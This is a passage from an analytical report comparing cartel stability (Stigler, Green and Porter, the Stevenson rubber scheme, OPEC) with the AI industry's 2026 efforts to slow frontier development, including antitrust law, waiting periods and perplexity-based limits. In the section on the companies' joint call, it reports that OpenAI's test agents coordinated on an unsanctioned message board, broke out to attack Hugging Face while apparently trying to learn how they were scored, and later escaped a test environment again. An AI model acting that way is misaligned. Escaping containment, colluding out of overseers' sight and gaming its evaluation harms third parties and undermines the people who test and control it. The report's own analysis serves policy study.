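| One member cheats | 25 | $45 | $625 | $250 |
| Open competition | 16 | $36 | $256 | $256 |
| Outsiders sell 10 tonnes, quotas hold | 10 | $50 | $300 | $300 |
| Outsiders sell 10 tonnes, one member cheats | 20 | $40 | $400 | $200 |
| Outsiders sell 15 tonnes, quotas hold | 10 | $45 | $250 | $250 |

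Under the earlier condition for compliance in a repeated game, a member keeps its quota only if its discount factor is at least 0.61 before the outsiders arrive, and at least 0.69 once they sell 10 tonnes. The cartel's high price pays for the outsiders' mines. When the outsiders sell 15 tonnes, members earn less than they would with no cartel, and the cartel collapses.

Members may also build capacity that their quotas do not let them use, because it strengthens their claim to a larger share at the next negotiation. This idle capacity adds to the temptation to cheat. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of the research, points out that it can also help a cartel, because members with spare capacity can threaten to flood the market if someone cheats or a new company enters.

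### Detecting a secret price cut

Cheating is safest when the other members cannot detect it. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms want to collude and asked when they could police their agreement. He thought the best method was probably to fix each member's share of the market, inspect everyone's output and make members who exceeded their shares compensate the rest. Nobody would then gain by undercutting. But this leaves records that prosecutors can find, so where collusion is illegal, firms may agree only on prices and then have to watch for secret discounts.

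Discounts to many small customers are hard to hide. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about each discount, it has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about at least one of 100, and is almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected firms to cheat mainly with large buyers. Rivals would have to infer those discounts from the customers they lost, some of whom would have left anyway. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50. Losing 20 might be bad luck, but a player who lost 400 out of 1,000 would conclude that the die was unfair.

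Stigler calculated how much business a firm cheating on a cartel could take from a rival before the rival should become suspicious. With two sellers and customers who return to their usual supplier 95 per cent of the time, the cheating firm could raise its sales by 6.9 per cent if there were 20 regular buyers, but by only 1.5 per cent if there were 400. Each additional rival gives the firm another source of customers, so its total incentive to cheat grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals. Cartels can most easily police sales to governments, because officials open sealed bids in public, revealing each firm's offer.

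### Price wars without cheating

Sometimes cartel members can see only the market price. A low price may mean that one of them has sold too much or that demand is weak. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed how a cartel could still survive. Its members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. A member keeps to its quota if the profit from overselling is no greater than the loss from making such a price war more likely.

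In the mining example, suppose weak demand alone starts a price war after one normal period in ten, and each war lasts four periods. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 then earns the equivalent of about $366 a period instead of $400. The threat of war deters it from selling 25 tonnes only if selling that much would raise the chance of a war from 10 per cent to at least 76 per cent. If prices were a less reliable sign of output, the members would need longer wars or looser quotas.

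In Green and Porter's model, no member of the cartel cheats, and every member knows this. They must still respond to a low price with a price war, because if they ignored it, members could safely oversell. A cartel with repeated price wars may therefore be working as its members intended, although an observer might think it kept collapsing.

Levenstein and Suslow doubt that successful cartels often work this way. In their survey, actual price wars were rarely a sign of success, and the best-organised cartels preferred to collect better information. The Sugar Institute, a trade body of American sugar refiners, heard accusations of cheating and let the accused firm defend itself. When firms broke the rules, the others mostly ignored it or did the same, without abandoning the agreement.

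### How long cartels last and what ends them

Levenstein and Suslow compared nine statistical samples and added case studies of nineteen industries. Some samples cover cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted, and others cover legal cartels, such as Japanese export associations. They left out state-run cartels, which have political as well as commercial aims.

Cartels lasted 3.7 to 10 years on average, depending on the sample. Many ended within a year, but in most samples 12 to 37 per cent lasted a decade or more. The case studies include fifty cartels, with a median life of six years and a mean of fourteen. The De Beers diamond cartel went a hundred years before its first breakdown. Five or six years is longer than most new American firms stayed in their markets between 1963 and 1982, when more than 60 per cent left within five years.

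These figures are rough. Prosecutors and historians find only some cartels, and successful ones tend to leave better records. The end of a cartel is also hard to date, because many break up and form again. Copper producers formed five cartels between 1888 and 1968. The first lasted two years and the last lasted nineteen.

Cheating directly ended fewer than a tenth of the cartels in the case studies. New entrants ended just over a third, disagreements among members ended about a quarter, and wars and legal action together ended another quarter. In the statistical samples, internal conflict accounts for between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns, but those figures combine secret cheating with open quarrels over market shares. Suspected cheating may have started some of the disagreements in the case studies, so they could understate its importance. Even so, they are strong evidence against the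 view that cartels nearly always collapse because of cheating.

Cartel members tend to quarrel when conditions change. A division that seemed fair when they signed looks unfair once one member cuts its costs or another loses its main customers. Members can get better at settling such disputes with practice. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed an effective cartel in 1894, and their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years.

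Entry usually becomes a bigger problem for a cartel over time, because outsiders need several years to respond to high prices. Levenstein and Suslow report an estimate that a cartel in its tenth year was 28 to 48 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. This is consistent with cartels undermining themselves, although changes in technology and demand also accumulate over those years and could also explain it.

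In later work on international cartels, Levenstein and Suslow found that financial weakness in member firms was an important cause of breakup, while market interest rates made little difference. A company that may soon run out of money has less reason to care about the cartel's future profits.

### The Stevenson rubber scheme

After the First World War, the price of rubber collapsed. British colonies grew most of the world's supply, and in November 1922 the British government began to restrict exports from Malaya and Ceylon under the Stevenson Plan. The Dutch East Indies, the other large producer, did not join.

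The rubber cartel of 1923 to 1928 was extremely profitable at first. Levenstein and Suslow cite a sample of 54 cartels in which the average price was 45 per cent above the cost of producing one more unit. The rubber cartel's markup was 400 per cent, the highest in the sample.

Growers in the Dutch East Indies received the high price without cutting their exports. Many smallholders there had already planted trees, so they could increase production quickly, and the high price encouraged them to plant more. The British colonies' share of world output fell from roughly 70 per cent to just over half. American tyre makers, who bought much of the rubber, began recovering it from old tyres. Firestone leased land for plantations in Liberia, and Ford acquired land in Brazil. The British government ended the scheme in November 1928.

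The Stevenson scheme closely fits the definition of a self-undermining regime. It raised the price, which strengthened the producers who had never joined. In 1934, after the Depression had made prices collapse again, the Dutch, French and Siamese governments joined Britain in a broader successor agreement to regulate exports, which removed the first scheme's main weakness.

### OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began assigning production quotas in 1982. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014) compared the quotas with monthly output up to 2009 and found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its limit 96 per cent of the time. Its nine principal members produced 10 per cent more than their quotas on average, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day. Algeria exceeded its quota in every month, Saudi Arabia in 82 per cent of months, and Iran, which had the best record,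 in 72 per cent.

OPEC may have expected some cheating and set its quotas low to allow for it, so Colgan ran three other tests. Countries' output grew about as fast in the five years after they joined as in the five years before. Changes in quotas explained less than 2 per cent of the month-to-month variation in the nine members' output. OPEC members did not deplete their reserves significantly more slowly than other producers, after he adjusted for differences such as reserves per person and the risk to investors.

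A reply published by the Council on Foreign Relations objects that countries may join OPEC just when their output would otherwise have accelerated, which would hide OPEC's effect in the first of these tests. There is also evidence that OPEC has market power. Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2017), in *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC*, used production costs from 1970 to 2014 to look for expensive oil that companies pumped while cheaper oil stayed in the ground. They attributed $105 billion to $163 billion of the resulting waste to OPEC's market power.

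Both findings can be right. Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia may restrict its own output to influence the price, although his statistical evidence for this is weak. If Saudi Arabia does this mostly alone, the world could pay more for oil even though the quotas hardly restrain most members.

Colgan thinks OPEC has lasted because membership brings prestige, including more foreign ambassadors, and requires little of members. OPEC's low demands resemble those of the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, but its members exceed even their easy production limits.

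Several members have nevertheless left. Qatar left in January 2019, saying it wanted to concentrate on natural gas. Ecuador left a year later, citing its public finances, and Angola left at the start of 2024 after rejecting a lower quota. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was a much larger producer than any of these. On 28 April 2026 it announced that on 1 May it would leave both OPEC and OPEC+, a wider alliance that includes Russia.

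Quotas were only part of the UAE's dispute with the other members. According to the Russian journal *Vneshneekonomicheskie Svyazi* (2026), which cited Reuters, the UAE complained that its Arab allies had not properly protected it from Iranian attacks. But *The Real Politics Behind UAE's OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) traces the exit to years of growing tension. The UAE had invested heavily in capacity that its quota kept idle, and in 2021 it held up an OPEC+ agreement until it won a larger allowance.

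The UAE's exit could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 per cent, according to US government data in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026). Three months after the exit, Vindobona judged in *OPEC+'s First Big Test Following the UAE's Withdrawal* (2026) that the alliance could still act, although the conflict over quotas continued.

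At the end of November 2026, The National carried a Reuters report that Iraq might suspend its OPEC membership and was asking for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day (*Iraq considers suspending Opec membership*, 2026). Iraq's oil ministry denied that it was considering leaving, but Iraq still wanted the larger quota (EconoTimes, *Iraq Rules Out OPEC Exit While Seeking 5.9 Million-Barrel-a-Day Quota*, 2026). Iraq was also arguing with Saudi Arabia over how much oil Iraq could produce, a dispute that Charter'97's *Iraq May Leave OPEC* (2026) links to OPEC's failure to agree on a clear production policy for 2027. When quotas depend on capacity, each member has a reason to build more capacity than its quota lets it use, and the more unused capacity a member has, the more it loses by staying.

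Commentators disagree about whether leaving OPEC benefits a member. Hanke and Orvin (2026), in *Iraq versus OPEC*, urge Iraq to follow the UAE in leaving. Bakr (2026), in *Leaving OPEC won’t give Venezuela its oil back*, argues that Venezuela would give up political leverage for little extra production. A member gains most by leaving if it has wells ready to use, as the UAE did.

### What lasting cartels had

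The evidence is mixed on whether smaller cartels last longer, though their members should find it easier to agree and to notice cheating. In one American sample, 64 per cent of cartels with more than ten firms lasted at least six years, compared with 52 per cent of smaller ones. Larger cartels usually had a trade association to organise them, which may explain their survival. A cartel's market share seems to matter more than its number of members. Three of the studies in Levenstein and Suslow's survey found that cartels with a larger share lasted longer.

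Many durable cartels also made members' output easy to observe or sold it for them. In seven of the nineteen industries, members sold through a joint agency, which left them little chance to offer secret discounts. In others, members sent their figures to an outside company, which returned only the totals.

Payments between members helped cartels adjust without a price war. Producers of citric acid, a food additive, fixed prices from 1991 to 1995 and compared their sales at the end of each year. A company that had exceeded its quota had to buy citric acid the following year from one that had fallen short. This took back some of the gain from overselling and compensated companies that had had a bad year.

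A dominant member can hold a cartel together if it is willing to bear the cost. Saudi Arabia cut its production in the early 1980s to support the oil price while other members exceeded their quotas. In 1985 it raised output to win back market share, and the price collapsed. The threat of another increase may restrain other members, but none of them could easily discipline Saudi Arabia.

Government support can also help cartels last. The Japanese export cartels, which their government actively supported, lasted ten years on average, the longest of any sample in the survey. But official support cannot always keep outsiders from entering the market. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, sometimes with the support of state regulators, and each attempt failed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt.

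### Where the comparison with AI fails

Developers that agreed to slow down would face some of the same pressures as cartel members. If customers wanted better models than the agreement allowed, a developer could break the agreement and sell one at a higher price, and outsiders would have time to catch up. As members' prospects diverged, they would probably also quarrel over the work the agreement still permitted.

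However, a cartel restricts output for profit, whereas a safety agreement tries to limit a danger that its members may share. An oil exporter that exceeds its quota risks a lower price. A developer that expects to share the danger has less to gain from cheating, and developers outside the agreement also have a reason to hold back. But a safety agreement's benefits are harder to see than the extra profits in cartel members' accounts, because nobody can directly observe a disaster that was prevented.

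Cartels and safety agreements also deserve different treatment from governments, because a successful cartel harms customers while a successful safety agreement may benefit them. Competition law does not always distinguish the two clearly, and the AI companies' attempt to slow down together in 2026 has already led to an antitrust suit.

The comparison between cartels and AI governance regimes is weakest on punishment. A cartel's members can respond to cheating by selling more themselves, repeatedly if necessary. When they lose that ability, the agreement may fail at once. The American company Dow had agreed to leave certain markets for bromine, an industrial chemical, to German producers. Dow began selling in those markets once war stopped the Germans from exporting, and therefore from retaliating. An AI developer that won a lasting lead could leave its rivals just as unable to retaliate.

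The price wars in Green and Porter's model also work only because members can restore their quotas afterwards. Buyers soon burn the extra oil sold during a price war, so the next period starts much like the last. If AI developers resumed their race because they wrongly suspected someone of cheating, they could agree to stop again, but they would keep the models and methods they had developed in the meantime.

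## The AI companies' 2026 attempt to slow down together

In September 2026, the heads of four leading American AI companies said publicly that their industry should develop AI more slowly. They used the term "pacing" for slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. They had no treaty or common inspector, and unlike members of a cartel, they had no obvious way to punish a company that broke its word.

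In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

### From a petition to a joint call

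In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It suggested the treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine. Anthropic would give up nothing unless its rivals accepted the offer, so the offer is weak evidence of the company's intentions either way.

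In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and senior scientists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

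The same month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

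In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the Hugging Face incident, which had done little damage, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The second was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) could now greatly reduce the danger. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from their misbehaviour.

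Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law required it. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

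According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the other companies replied within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, agreed with the direction but said the details needed to be worked out. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, people would know they were only trying to capture their regulator.

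### What the companies promised

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

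Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's general direction that week, but ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), a survey of the companies' positions four days later, listed only Anthropic and OpenAI as having committed to evaluators. OpenAI also endorsed national safety requirements and international standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, although his chief AI scientist had signed the July statement.

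Even the two companies that made a commitment did not promise any particular speed. An embedded evaluator can report that a company broke a promise about pacing only if the company made one. Amodei described the evaluators as the step that would make later promises verifiable. That order is sensible, but it meant the industry could accept the first step without slowing at all.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman later wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Late that month, Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. A company that stops work after its own safety failure may not be willing to stop after a rival's.

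### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, and cite the public exchange of 12 September and the July statement as evidence. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

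Amodei had anticipated the problem and used his essay to ask the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

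The request made the companies look as if they wanted protection from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached both Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption. It describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry's power, called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed structured safety talks instead.

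In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted the agencies to explain what existing law allows. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted advance regulation instead, arguing that the major developers had already shown that safety did not motivate them. The Chamber chose the panel, so it may not represent antitrust lawyers in general, but almost none of its members supported a statutory exemption, even though the Chamber describes the group as politically diverse.

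### Why one company may stop but several may not agree to

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A company that stops work on its own does not violate Section 1, because it has made no agreement with anyone. Competitors that agree to stop have agreed to restrict output, and courts usually treat such agreements as illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

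*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this law to coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards, and the developers resume work once the models meet set safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which carry very different legal risks.

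| Version | Why a company pauses | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | It decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It has signed a contract with its competitors | Considerable, because courts may treat the contract as illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | It has a separate contract with an auditor that all the companies use | Easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
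| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders it to | None |

Companies that agree to pause may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of their work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as contrary to the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which rests on the assumption that competition gives better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic if the danger were catastrophic and fell on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by state attorneys general that federal officials cannot stop.

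The terms that would make a pause effective are also the best evidence against the companies that agreed to it. A pause needs firm commitments, a duty to notify, inspection and a penalty for breaking it, and a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that an agreement exists. Stigler saw the same problem in cartels, where the records that help members catch cheats also help prosecutors. The exchange of 12 September had none of these terms, so it was useless as a pause. Their absence may help the companies in court, since judges do not treat rivals' parallel conduct as a violation without an agreement behind it.

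*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several ways to change the law. An existing statute protects joint research from per se condemnation but excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow temporary, reviewable limits tied to a specific danger. The antitrust agencies could also replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, so his doubting the AI companies doesn't necessarily mean he opposes all guidance. The simplest solution would be a law ordering developers to stop at set thresholds, because complying with it would not count as a conspiracy.

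### Waiting periods and a delayed training run

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed principles for a federal law. One principle is a speed limit on AI research done by AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. A few weeks earlier, it had said that it met the threshold in its own policy for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

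Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company would use the time to improve the new model's alignment and protect its weights (trained parameters) from theft, and would wait longer if progress was poor. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 staff into safety and security work. No security incident prompted the delay (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

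Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a six-week wait may do little to delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the later pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the company may reach the market six weeks late without its research falling six weeks behind.

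The waiting period would slow progress more. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results for superintelligence, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the best model already in service, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement adds little confidence. But if they are even roughly right, these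 measures would fall far short of the year or two that Amodei wanted in September.

### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI proposed a limit on capability instead of time. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that the industry agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. A week later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea and asked that companies show adequate safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

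OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the results as losses, the logarithms of perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1. Companies would not cross the first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

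The measure is attractive because every company could use the same number as its limit and check a model against it before the model has any users. But the scores of GPT-3.5 and models that can do research mathematics differ by less than a quarter of a point, so a small difference in the test could decide whether a model was over the limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that each company tests its models on its own private code, so their scores cannot be compared. A company that sets its own test could also make a model appear to be under the limit by choosing code that is harder to predict, which would give the same model a worse score.

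Kaplan's most damaging objection is that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which companies use after pretraining to improve models by rewarding outputs that score well. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. If companies capped only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned might be the more dangerous path. Navies similarly built cruisers after the Washington Treaty limited their battleships.

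A limit could combine perplexity with tests of the finished model, and outsiders could run both on the same hidden material. Neither of OpenAI's two essays proposed outside checks, but Kaplan's reply suggested embedded evaluators. A joint limit would also be legally riskier than anything Anthropic had done alone, because competitors would be agreeing not to build certain products.

### Promises that depend on rivals

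Before 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies that let them relax their safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 allowed a similar adjustment if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

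Anthropic loosened its policy again in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back models for which it lacked adequate safeguards. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). The new policy promised transparency and safety efforts that matched those of rivals, but it constrained the company much less. Anthropic described the change as a pragmatic response to politics and competition.

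Such clauses can support cooperation. A company tempted to cut its safeguards knows the others may follow, which would erase its advantage and increase the danger to them all. But the clauses also make the industry's safeguards depend on its least careful company. Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing in a given year, independently of the others, and one lapse releases them all. The chance that the safeguards fail that year is 27 per cent with three companies and 41 per cent with five.

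A company might also relax its safeguards because it wrongly believed that a rival had done so, much as cartel members start price wars when they mistake weak demand for cheating. Embedded evaluators could reduce such mistakes if they were allowed to tell other companies what they found. The company would find it hard to restore its safeguards, because it would have to withdraw models that its customers were already using.

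Amodei argues for acting first without any such condition. He claims that good practices spread through competition, because recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. OpenAI's prompt adoption of embedded evaluators fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, so Anthropic has to race to set an example, which makes the others race too. Competition for recruits probably does spread visible practices that are easy to adopt, such as evaluators, but there is little sign yet that it can spread a practice that makes a company fall behind its rivals.

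### Who loses and how they could escape

Investors had the most obvious reason to object, since they had paid for rapid growth, but so far they have not seemed alarmed. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters figures showing that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day it announced its delay. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect the six-week delay to cost the company much. A delay of a year, or a visible loss of customers to a rival, would be a harder test of their support.

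Whether companies behind the leader would gain or lose depends on the rule. A capability ceiling stops the leader first and lets the others catch up. A waiting period applies to every company at every step, so it tends to preserve the existing order, which gives companies hoping to overtake more reason to resent it. Meta and other companies outside the arrangement can win customers while their rivals hold back, but they also risk Congress turning their rivals' practices into law, which is the basis of the "moat-digging" complaint.

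Companies can easily escape their commitments because few are binding. Meta has not joined. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise or invoke a clause about its rivals. It can technically comply with a waiting period by arguing that a new model does not significantly advance the frontier, and with a perplexity limit by shifting work to reinforcement learning. A company that scores itself can make such judgments in its own favor, so it has little need to cheat.

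The gain from breaking out would probably grow if the companies really slowed down. As AI does more of the research, a month's lead produces more progress, so a company that broke out would be more likely to gain a lasting advantage. A long-lasting ceiling would also leave companies with growing stocks of chips and untried methods, much as the nuclear test moratorium left the laboratories with untested designs. The waiting period is better in this respect because a company holds back one model for two or three months and can then release it, so the temptation to break out does not keep growing.

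As of December 2026, the companies' own measures were too light to undermine themselves. They resembled the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues describe, which last because they require little. But a slowdown long enough to gain a year or two would undermine itself unless it also bound Meta and the leading Chinese developers, or unless members came to fear the shared danger more than losing their lead.

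### How much a lead allows

Amodei replies to worries about falling behind that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A large lead does make it easier to slow down, but the time it provides is limited. If the American companies are eight months ahead and halve their speed while a rival abroad continues as before, the rival gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 16 months. By then the Americans have made eight months' progress instead of 16, so slowing down has gained them eight months. If they slow to three-quarters speed, the rival takes 32 months to catch up, but the total gain is still eight months.

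Amodei accepted this limit in September, when he wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The lead would allow a somewhat longer slowdown if the rival advances partly by distillation, which means training its models on the outputs of stronger American ones. The rival's progress would then also slow when the American models stopped improving so quickly.

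The reply works less well between the American companies, because none of them leads the others by more than a few months. A six-week delay uses up an eighth of a one-year lead but half of a three-month one. If they all slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind the others, which is why the companies wanted to coordinate. Under antitrust law, however, each can only slow down alone.

### What could replace it

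Shared inspection is the most likely next arrangement because it has already begun. The White House Accord of 29 September encouraged similar steps across the industry, and Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. Each company can hire the same evaluators under a separate contract and publish its own limits for them to check. The legal risk stays fairly low as long as one company's failure does not oblige another to stop. Evaluators would make secret breaches harder, but they could not stop a company from openly changing its limits.

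Mandatory rules would solve more of the problem because they would bind Meta as well as the willing companies. They would also remove the antitrust objection, so even the plaintiffs in the class action do not oppose them. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". But Lotz reported at the end of November that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. If Congress acts, companies that helped write the rules will have an advantage over those that were excluded, which will then have a reason to seek repeal.

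Without such a law, one company could restart the race if it decided that its latest model gave it a chance at a lasting lead, or that waiting any longer was too risky. The others would then have a reason to relax their own safeguards, and those whose policies promise only to match rivals' efforts could do so without breaking that promise.

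## A pause or slowdown imposed by one country

A national law would bind companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily, and it would remove the antitrust risk that kept the others from agreeing on limits in 2026. But it would not bind companies in other countries, so much of the argument over an American pause concerns what China would do in the meantime.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

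In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on other advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Nobody could develop or deploy such a system, or one that could easily be modified to reach that level. The pause on other work would last until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and could review models. People who broke or tried to circumvent these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

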